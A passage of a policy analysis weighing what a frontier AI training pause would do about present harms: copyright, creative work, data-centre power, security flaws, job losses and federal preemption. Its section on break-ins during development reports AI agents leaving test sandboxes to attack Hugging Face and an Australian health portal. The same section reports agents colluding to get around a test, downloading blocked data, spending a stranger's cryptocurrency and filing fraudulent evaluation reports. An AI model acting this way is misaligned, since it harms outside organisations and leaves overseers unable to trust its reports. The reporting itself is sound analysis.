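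The largest open case is against OpenAI, where newspapers claim rights in 10.8 million works. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes an OpenAI post that collected supportive filings and left out those for the other side. The Justice Department told the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Visual artists are suing separately in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, and Cleary Gottlieb expected decisive motions in that case in 2026 (*The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*).

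In a court filing, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, agrees that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. Fetching a page is part of inference, so it would continue under a training pause however strict the threshold. For a newspaper that depends on readers visiting its site, this use may now be more damaging than training.

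European rulings disagree on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. The London court decided that Stable Diffusion's weights do not. The Munich court decided that OpenAI's model does store song lyrics, because users could extract them, and held OpenAI responsible for the output, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*. Tobitt (2025), in *Publishers versus AI*, reports that Getty, the claimant in the London case, can take parts of its case further.

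If the London court is right, the copying ended when training did, and the only remedy is payment for past copying. Under the Munich court's view, a company infringes for as long as it keeps the model in use, so a judge could order it to stop hosting an existing model. A training pause would not give creators that remedy.

### Banning unlicensed training, or charging for it

PauseAI's proposed ban on training with copyrighted material has no compute threshold, so it would cover the image, voice and music generators that a pause would miss. The group argues that the ban would help with copyright problems and slow both the growth of inequality and progress towards superintelligence. Like the pause, the ban would apply only to future training.

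A literal ban could also hurt the creators it is meant to protect, because copyright automatically covers nearly everything written or drawn in living memory, including works whose owners want to sell a licence. Drafters would have to allow training with consent, which would turn the proposal into a licensing requirement. Creators could then refuse or ask for money, but this wouldn't save their jobs, as Firefly shows. Large companies can pay for data or already own it, so the models would still exist, and a few rich firms would face less competition.

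AI companies already pay some copyright owners. In 2024 News Corp made a deal with OpenAI that its *Wall Street Journal* valued at more than $250 million over five years. HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a title for a three-year licence to train on their nonfiction books, half of what an AI company was paying. In late 2025 Universal Music settled with the music generator Udio, and Warner Music with another generator, Suno. Each label agreed to license music for new versions of the generator. A session musician's share of such money depends on their contract with the label.

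A pause might reduce creators' income from licensing their work to AI laboratories. A laboratory that can't start a large pretraining run has less use for a novelist's backlist, though it would still want current news to show in its answers. Creators could have fewer buyers for their work and still be unpaid for its past use.

Levies would avoid both problems. Many European countries already add a small charge to the price of copying devices and blank media, and collecting societies pay the money to rights holders. The Dutch copyright scholar Martin Senftleben has proposed a similar charge on what generative AI produces. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any lawfully obtained work in return for royalties. A levy on sales would raise money from models trained years ago and would continue to do so during a pause.

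A levy may pay each creator disappointingly little. If AI companies sold $50 billion of services a year in participating countries, a 1 per cent levy would raise $500 million, or $500 each if divided equally among a million creators. Dividing it by use would be fairer, but nobody can reliably say how much a given picture contributed to a model's output. A levy would also take away creators' right to refuse, which some care about more than the money.

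### Contracts, likeness rights and income support

The most direct limits on replacement so far have come from strikes. The contract that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023 bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or making writers use it, and requires them to tell writers when material they hand over is AI-generated. The actors' contract that year required consent and pay for digital replicas, which are computer copies of a particular performer. Video game performers won similar terms in 2025 after a strike of almost a year. During a future strike, they can also withdraw consent for their replicas to be used in new material.

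These terms govern how employers use any AI system, old or new, so they apply with or without a pause. But they bind only the companies that sign them, and most illustrators and translators are self-employed. American competition law generally treats independent contractors who agree on prices as a cartel. The European Commission relaxed the equivalent rule for many solo workers in 2022, and a similar change in the United States would let an illustrators' guild bargain as the actors do.

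People who have no union can sometimes rely on likeness rights, which stop others from using someone's face or voice commercially without permission. Tennessee extended its law to imitated voices in 2024, and California now voids some contracts that let a replica replace a performer but don't clearly describe how it will be used. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say they recorded scripts for a company that told them the recordings were for limited uses, and later heard clones of their voices on sale. In 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their copyright and trademark claims but let their claims under the state's likeness and consumer protection laws proceed.

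Likeness rights don't help an actor who loses a part to a synthetic voice that resembles nobody in particular. They also don't cover style. An add-on file trained on one illustrator's pictures can produce new pictures in her style, and copyright protects particular pictures rather than a way of drawing. The illustrator may have a claim over the copying done to make the file, if she can find out who made it.

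Income support suits the creative trades well because recipients don't have to show why they lost work, and almost no individual can prove that AI took a particular commission. From 2022 Ireland paid 2,000 artists, chosen by lottery, €325 a week for three years, and compared them with applicants who weren't chosen. The recipients spent more time on their art and were less anxious about money, and the government decided to continue the scheme. Such support is expensive, though. Paying 2,000 artists cost about €34 million a year, and more than 8,000 applicants were eligible.

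### Separate outcomes for the two harms

Under a frontier training pause, the loss of creative work would continue and probably grow. Clients are still learning to use the old tools that replaced the first commissions, and to pay less, and most of the better image, voice and music models of the next few years would fall below the thresholds. A long pause that employers believed would last could slow the loss of staff jobs, and the MIRI draft or Plan A's opening stop could delay models that make whole films or translate whole books without much human help, but neither would bring back work already lost. Cheaper inference could add a little to the losses, but generated text and pictures already cost so much less than commissioned work that clients who still hire illustrators rarely do so because of price.

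Unpaid use of creative work would grow more slowly under a pause. Companies would stop copying works for the training runs it covered, but would keep copying them to train smaller models and to generate answers that reproduce web pages. Creators would be paid for past copying only if a court, a settlement or a levy provided for it. A ruling for the newspapers suing OpenAI would do more for people whose work has already been used in training than any of the pause proposals would.

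## Present harms that a pause would reduce

Some of the harm that AI already causes comes from building and testing new frontier models, so a pause would reduce it. AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers during developers' tests, and the data centres where companies train models use power and water that their neighbours also need. A pause would do less to reduce two other harms, the discovery of security flaws and the loss of office jobs, because existing models would keep contributing to both.

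### Break-ins during development

Developers train a new model by having it attempt many tasks, such as hacking, writing software and doing research, and they test how well it does them. They are supposed to keep the model in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from other computers. If the sandbox isn't fully cut off, the model's actions can affect outsiders.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, when they broke into Hugging Face, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence agency. OpenAI first suspected that one or two agents were responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*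 (2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board to work out how to get past a common hacking test.

OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account on another service.

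In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website while researching medical spending for an internal evaluation. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public page, without a password. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of program files and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patients' records.

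*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents by October, most of them from May and June. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. Another paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency. Other companies have had similar incidents. *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach 'obviously unacceptable'* (Gulf News, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's models got into three organisations during tests, and *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini guessed passwords.

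| Incident in 2026 | What the developer was doing | Could an existing model do it again? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Testing hacking ability | Yes, if someone repeated the test in a leaky sandbox |
| Medicare portal | Testing research ability | Yes, especially a version without the usual safeguards |
| Cryptocurrency payment | Testing a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family | Yes |
| Gemini and three companies | Testing cybersecurity skills | Yes; Google sells Gemini to the public |
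| False evaluation reports | Using a model to grade other models | Yes; grading is inference |

All of these incidents could therefore happen during a pause, but less often, because companies run most of these tests to develop new models. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of past attempts by agents in training and evaluation. If a pause cut the number of attempts by four-fifths and the rate of incidents per attempt stayed the same, 19 incidents would become about four. The rate could also fall, since a lab that tested the same model repeatedly would learn how it misbehaves. But engineers with no new model to train might run more agents on other work.

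A halt to pretraining alone would let much of this activity continue, because it is evaluation or reinforcement learning, which is a form of post-training. Reinforcement learning may also be one cause of the misbehaviour. In the hospital data case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that when a scoring program misses cheating, the model is rewarded for it and becomes more likely to cheat again. A pause would not remove habits that existing models have learned this way.

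OpenAI tried something close to a partial pause after the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, while smaller runs, evaluations and product work continued. The latest incident on OpenAI's list dates from 6 October, when a model it used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. One incident is too few to estimate a rate, especially as OpenAI found many of the earlier incidents only months later.

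OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. If this works and other developers do the same, it should reduce such break-ins more than a pause would. A law could require the block.

Faster notification would also help. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. Even then, it only emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Counting from 12 August, the deadline would have been 27 August under California's rule and 15 August under New York's. But the reports go to state authorities, and a breach that injured nobody might not count as critical.

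Courts may also decide who is liable. In August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, and California sued the company in November. Australia's inquiry is considering whether prosecutors could bring criminal charges, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). None of these actions depends on whether training continues.

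### Flaws in software and cryptography

A model looks for a security flaw by reading a program's code, suggesting where a mistake might be and running tests to check. All of this is inference, so existing models could keep finding flaws during a pause.

Better models find software flaws that earlier ones missed, and a pause would delay those discoveries. Suppose today's models could find 1,000 serious flaws in a set of programs and have found 300 so far, and next year's models would find another 500. A pause would keep those 500 hidden for longer, but people would go on finding the 700 that today's models can still find, perhaps faster if companies moved chips from training to inference. Downloadable models that can write working attacks, such as GLM 5.3, would also remain available.

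Defenders also want models that are good at hacking. OpenAI argued after the Hugging Face break-in that such models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them much faster. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Both companies benefit from wide access to AI, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives, because security teams can't fix flaws they don't know about.

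It is less clear whether defenders would gain from a pause. If no new models were released, a company could run the best available model over its own code and fix what it found, and an attacker with the same model would then find little. At present, companies must repeat that work with each new release, and rushed patching does damage too. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and that the US director of national intelligence blamed this patching for an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA).

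But a pause would also shorten defenders' head start. The strongest hacking models are hosted, so their makers can give trusted security teams access first, while the downloadable models that criminals can use without supervision are six or seven months behind. If the leaders stopped and the others kept training below the threshold, that gap would shrink. Old routers, hospital equipment and abandoned programs would be the most exposed, because nobody is repairing them. A pause would probably help large companies that patch promptly and do little for everyone else.

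Weaknesses in cryptography take longer to repair. Encryption and digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that take too long to solve, so a faster method can endanger every system that uses the same scheme. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys, a short-key version of a common scheme. One gets round older protections on signatures, and the other concerns breaking such keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). The US standards agency told federal bodies to stop signing with these keys by the end of 2013. Users of the keys have therefore had a long warning, but a weakness in a scheme that is still widely used would be much worse.

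Existing models made these discoveries, so the relevant limit is on research rather than training. The *New York Times* reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

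The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. That is a good reason to use a pause to replace vulnerable cryptographic schemes, and governments and companies can start now.

### Power, water and neighbours

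A training run uses electricity for months and produces heat that data centres often remove by evaporating water. Serving customers also uses electricity and water, so a pause would reduce this use only to the extent that companies switched chips off. That depends on how they divide their computing between training, research and inference.

Few companies publish the split between training and inference, and the available estimates measure different things. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) counted the energy Google used for machine learning over three years. *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) reported how Meta divided its power capacity for AI. Both predate ChatGPT and include systems that choose advertisements or rank posts. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on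 computing in 2024, including $5 billion on research and training. Deloitte forecast that inference would make up about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026.

The saving from a pause is then:

cut in AI power use = share of computing stopped × share of freed chips switched off

If a pause stopped all training and research, and companies switched off half of the freed chips, the four estimates would give these results:

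| Estimate | Training and research | Inference | Cut in AI power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 to 2021 | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Meta, 2022 | 30% | 70% | 15% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 70% | About 30% | 35% |
| Deloitte's forecast for 2026 | About 33% | About 67% | 17% |

Most proposals would stop much less than that. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. If those final runs were 10 per cent of a company's computing, stopping them and switching off half the chips they used would cut its computing by 5 per cent. While AI companies are short of capacity for customers, they would probably switch off far fewer than half, and if they moved every chip to inference, there would be no reduction.

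AI is also only part of what data centres do. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity, and would use 325 to 580 by 2028. If AI now accounted for half of their power, a 17 per cent cut in AI use would lower the data centres' total by about 8 per cent. At the low end of the laboratory's forecast, demand grows by 13 per cent a year, which would offset that cut in eight or nine months.

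The larger effect would be on construction. A company that expected a long pause would have less reason to build its next large data centre, so power demand would grow more slowly, which matters for household bills. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing power supplies for 2025–26 to data centres, including some that utilities had only forecast. A pause that lowered those forecasts would lower such costs even while existing chips kept running.

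A few harms come from training itself. Choukse and colleagues (2025) explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that thousands of chips calculate in step and then wait while they exchange results. The whole site's power draw rises and falls with them, which can strain the local grid. Inference for many separate customers draws power more smoothly, so a pause would reduce this problem even if every chip stayed in use.

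A pause might not reduce pollution around a particular data centre. xAI trained its Grok models at a site in Memphis, where the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 gas turbines without air permits in 2025. The county later permitted 15. If the company used the same turbines to power Grok's answers to customers, a pause would not help the residents who breathe the exhaust.

Local rules on data centres apply whatever the chips are used for. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centre construction, and that the industry lost nearly all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mentioned utility bills, water use and air pollution. Utilities can also protect other customers through their prices. Since 2025 AEP Ohio has made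 large new data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they say they need, even if they use less, so that households don't pay for lines and substations built for a project that never opens.

### How much a delay would postpone job losses

As in the creative trades, a pause could protect only jobs that existing models can't do, and only temporarily. The best available estimates of the delay come from a model of Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day waiting period, not of a training pause.

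The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, forecasts two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the waiting period would delay the first by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

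These are medians of very wide ranges. They also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The delay would be shorter if companies could use small upgrades immediately. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout.

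The waiting period works by slowing a loop in which each model helps researchers build the next. A short delay to one training run barely slows it. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the later run presumably starts with better methods.

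The 3.5 to 5 months is not an estimate of the effect of a pause. A pause that stopped all research and training everywhere would delay both milestones by at least roughly its own length. One that stopped only the largest runs would do less, because researchers could keep improving smaller models and collecting ideas to use after it ended. Even so, if that narrower pause lasted several years, it should delay automation by much more than the six-week figure implies, since researchers would eventually run out of improvements that don't require a large run.

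An office worker who earns $5,000 a month and would lose the job as soon as AI could do it would keep $17,500 to $25,000 in wages if a pause delayed that by 3.5 to 5 months. In practice, few employers would dismiss people that quickly. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that organisations change slowly, delaying AI's capabilities by a few months might make little difference to when people lose their jobs. Either way, a delay only postpones job losses, so workers would still need unemployment insurance, retraining and notice of mass layoffs. The delay is useful mainly if governments use it to improve these protections.

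### If only one country pauses

All of this assumes that every country pauses. Abdullahi's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* quotes President Trump, who does not want to restrict American companies so much that "all of a sudden we come in second to China". If the United States paused alone, Chinese laboratories, which are only months behind, would presumably keep training.

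Lifland accepts the point about China and still wants an American pause. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States should stop now to show that it is serious and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, it should resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Lifland's argument is about superintelligence, but it also applies to present harms. An American pause could reduce them if it led to a treaty, but if the talks failed, it would mostly change where they came from.

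A country that paused alone would reduce some of these harms at home more than others. Power and water use are local, so it could relieve its own towns even if the same data centres were built abroad. Break-ins cross borders. An American company's agent got into an Australian server, and a foreign laboratory's agent could get into an American one. Flaws found in one country also expose users of the same software everywhere.

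Jobs would be the hardest to protect. An American employer could still replace workers by downloading a better Chinese model or buying services from a foreign company that used one. Congress could forbid American companies to use such models, but a competitor in Canada or India could use them to win the work.

If some laboratories secretly violated a pause, similar leaks would occur on a smaller scale. A hidden laboratory would have strong reasons not to report an escaped agent, because doing so would reveal the laboratory. It would also lack outside evaluators like those who found that the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, not one or two.

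## Whether a pause would help or delay laws on present harms

Most remedies for present harms need a legislature, regulator or court to act. Some critics of the pause campaign think it distracts lawmakers from that work, while some supporters think a pause would give lawmakers time for it. Federal bills on frontier AI could also override state laws that already deal with present harms.

### The claim that future risks crowd out present ones

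*Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but explains how focusing on them might distract from present harms. Its paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) objects to multiplying small probabilities by enormous future populations. If a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives on average. By that measure, no rule on hiring software could matter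 as much. The paper also argues that this focus suits AI companies, because long-term risks don't threaten their current business.

Their evidence of influence is funding and access to lawmakers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy.

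The Heinrich example shows that people worried about future risks had access to an important senator, but not that any bill on present harms failed as a result. The $336 million is also weak evidence, because the money might not otherwise have gone to research on bias. Many people who want a pause fear for those alive now, so their case doesn't depend on a trillion future people.

### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

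The best test of the distraction claim measured public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

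In each experiment, some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper's style, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

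People who read the headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance after correcting for the many hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found no significant effect, and its estimate was slightly in the other direction.

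The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people dismiss bias or job losses. They can't show what years of such coverage would do, and most of the participants were American. They also provide little evidence about legislatures. A person can worry about two problems at once without worrying less about either, but a committee that spends a month on a frontier bill has a month less for a bill on deepfakes, and a regulator's budget pays for a fixed number of investigators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

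Other research suggests that pause campaigners have good reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigning on present harms could draw more attention to them, but it could also leave people believing that a pause would fix them.

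### Time to legislate, and enforcement as a brake

In 2023 Mark Rodseth, an executive at the technology company CI&T, said in ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?* that a pause would create "a breathing space" for regulation. He also compared the proposed six-month pause to throwing a brick into the Grand Canyon.

How much a pause would help depends on why a law is late. The European Union postponed its rules on high-risk AI because companies were still waiting for technical standards, which would be easier to write if the technology stopped changing. A pause of several years might help in that case. It would help much less with a bill that everyone understands but that party leaders won't put to a vote.

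Some people would start with strict enforcement of existing law, mainly copyright, privacy and product liability, and let that slow frontier development. Enforcement so far has changed how companies get data and sell products more than how fast they train. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over pirated books and kept its models. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

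Regulators can use a stronger remedy and order a company to delete its models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. An order to delete a leading language model would cost its developer far more than most fines. But the developer could train a replacement on lawfully obtained data, so the delay might last months rather than years. The richest companies could most easily afford the retraining.

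Strict enforcement would help the people already harmed, even if it didn't slow AI training. A pause would help them only if another law were passed too.

### What happened to these laws in 2026

No pause was in force in 2026, so the year's events can only show whether the debate about a pause affected other laws. That debate grew quickly after the summer's break-ins and the AI executives' September call for a slowdown.

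ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump had warned them not to. States introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

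Some legislatures dealt with both kinds of risk in the same session. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that California's governor had signed bills on chatbots and on independent audits by mid-September. The legislature had also passed a bill, then awaiting the governor's decision, that would forbid employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or dismiss someone. Employers who relied mainly on software would need a person to corroborate its output.

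In December a trade association for technology companies published a review of the year's state bills, and Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, described interest from both parties. The association may be inclined to stress how many of these laws there are because its members have to comply with them, but the chatbot laws also support this account.

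Some state laws suffered setbacks. Colorado weakened its law on algorithmic discrimination in May, before the summer's break-ins, and a court put Minnesota's ban on nudify tools on hold while it considers a free-speech challenge. Neither setback seems to have happened because lawmakers shifted their attention to superintelligence.

Congress did much less. On 13 January the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue those who knowingly make or share sexual deepfakes of them without consent. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* puts the damages at $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. In November, CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported that the bill had stalled in the House. If the House doesn't vote before it breaks in December, supporters will have to start again, according to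 Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*.

The reported reason for the delay is unrelated to AI. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed a report that Republican leaders were holding the bill back to keep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat who might run for president in 2028, from claiming a win. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it may be wrong. Even if it is, the bill had already waited eight months when the executives called for a slowdown.

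A second bill would create a federal right over AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that a Senate committee was about to vote on it. Fraud rules were moving slowly long before the argument about the pace of AI development, and the FTC still had not finished its 2024 proposal on the impersonation of individuals.

The year's events therefore give little support to the distraction claim, at least for the states, though they can't rule it out because nobody knows how many more bills would have passed if frontier AI had received less attention. They also give little support to the breathing-space argument, since states passed laws on chatbots while the technology was changing fast, and the House held up a bill that needed no further technical work.

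### Federal override of state law

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject. This is called preemption, and it may threaten laws on present harms more than distraction does. Several of the year's federal proposals would pair regulation of frontier developers with preemption of some state law.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) described the bill as a freeze on consumer protection. In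 July the two representatives introduced a later version as the FRONTIER Act. In September, Senate negotiators had their own draft, which would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Anthropic took a narrower position in its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It said Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework. Any override should be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate areas like child safety and consumer protection. The federal rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies with large AI revenues or research budgets.

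In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Proposal | State laws it would override | State laws it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| House draft, June | Laws "targeting the development of AI models", for three years | Presumably laws on how people use AI |
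| Anthropic's framework, June | Only laws on the safety functions that a strong federal law covers | Child safety, consumer protection and other subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Frontier AI laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois | Child safety and some others |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Laws on frontier disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Child safety, civil rights, whistleblowing and common-law liability |

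Critics' main objection to the October draft was that it did too little about catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft treats most state law much as the FRONTIER Act does, but would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Evaluators would not need a licence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the draft falls well short of the strong federal standard that Anthropic had made its condition for an override.

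Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the override wording "not precise enough" and promised a revision. Cimino said the draft favoured state powers where it was ambiguous, and that the new version would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

Most state laws on chatbots, hiring and sexual deepfakes would probably survive the October draft, so it threatens protections against present harms less than the argument about it might suggest. The main loss would be state rules on reporting incidents, which matter for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. The federal power to block a model would not make up for a lost consumer law, because it would apply only to imminent risks from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The risk would also have to be of more than $1 billion in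 damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, so the power would not cover a chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide.

The June House wording would cause more trouble, because some rules on present harms apply to developers. A requirement to audit hiring software concerns the software's use and would probably survive. But a state law that made developers test video models for child abuse images before release would arguably target development, and so might California's requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data. Courts would have to decide, and a company could delay such a law for years by suing.

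A federal pause law could bring the same problem. Cimino says some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also limit regulation by states or the federal government. If so, they might vote for a pause only if the law also overrode state laws. Drafters could reduce the harm by overriding only state rules on the same subject. For example, they could forbid states to set their own compute thresholds, which would leave deepfake laws in place, rather than forbid them to regulate AI models, which would affect those laws too.

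### Using a pause's inspectors and records for other harms

A verified pause would create new institutions, including chip registries, inspectors and licensing offices. Governments might use some of them against present harms.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the enforcement measures in eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Five would monitor power consumption, and five would protect whistleblowers. Two would require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, and two would license developers or users.

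Customer checks could help against fraud and nudify sites, because an investigator who traced a site to a cloud company could ask who had rented the chips. But the site's owner could give a false name or move to a smaller provider, and the checks would miss anyone who used a gaming card at home. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards.

The difference in scale is very large. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. Making deepfakes takes far less. Running an image model the size of Flux once takes about a third of the computation needed to train it on one picture, or 10^14 FLOP, and producing an image may take 30 such steps:

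30 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^15 FLOP per image

An H100 at 30 per cent of its full speed would need about ten seconds to make an image. At that rate, the sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored sites could make almost 140,000 images a day, enough for a large nudify business.

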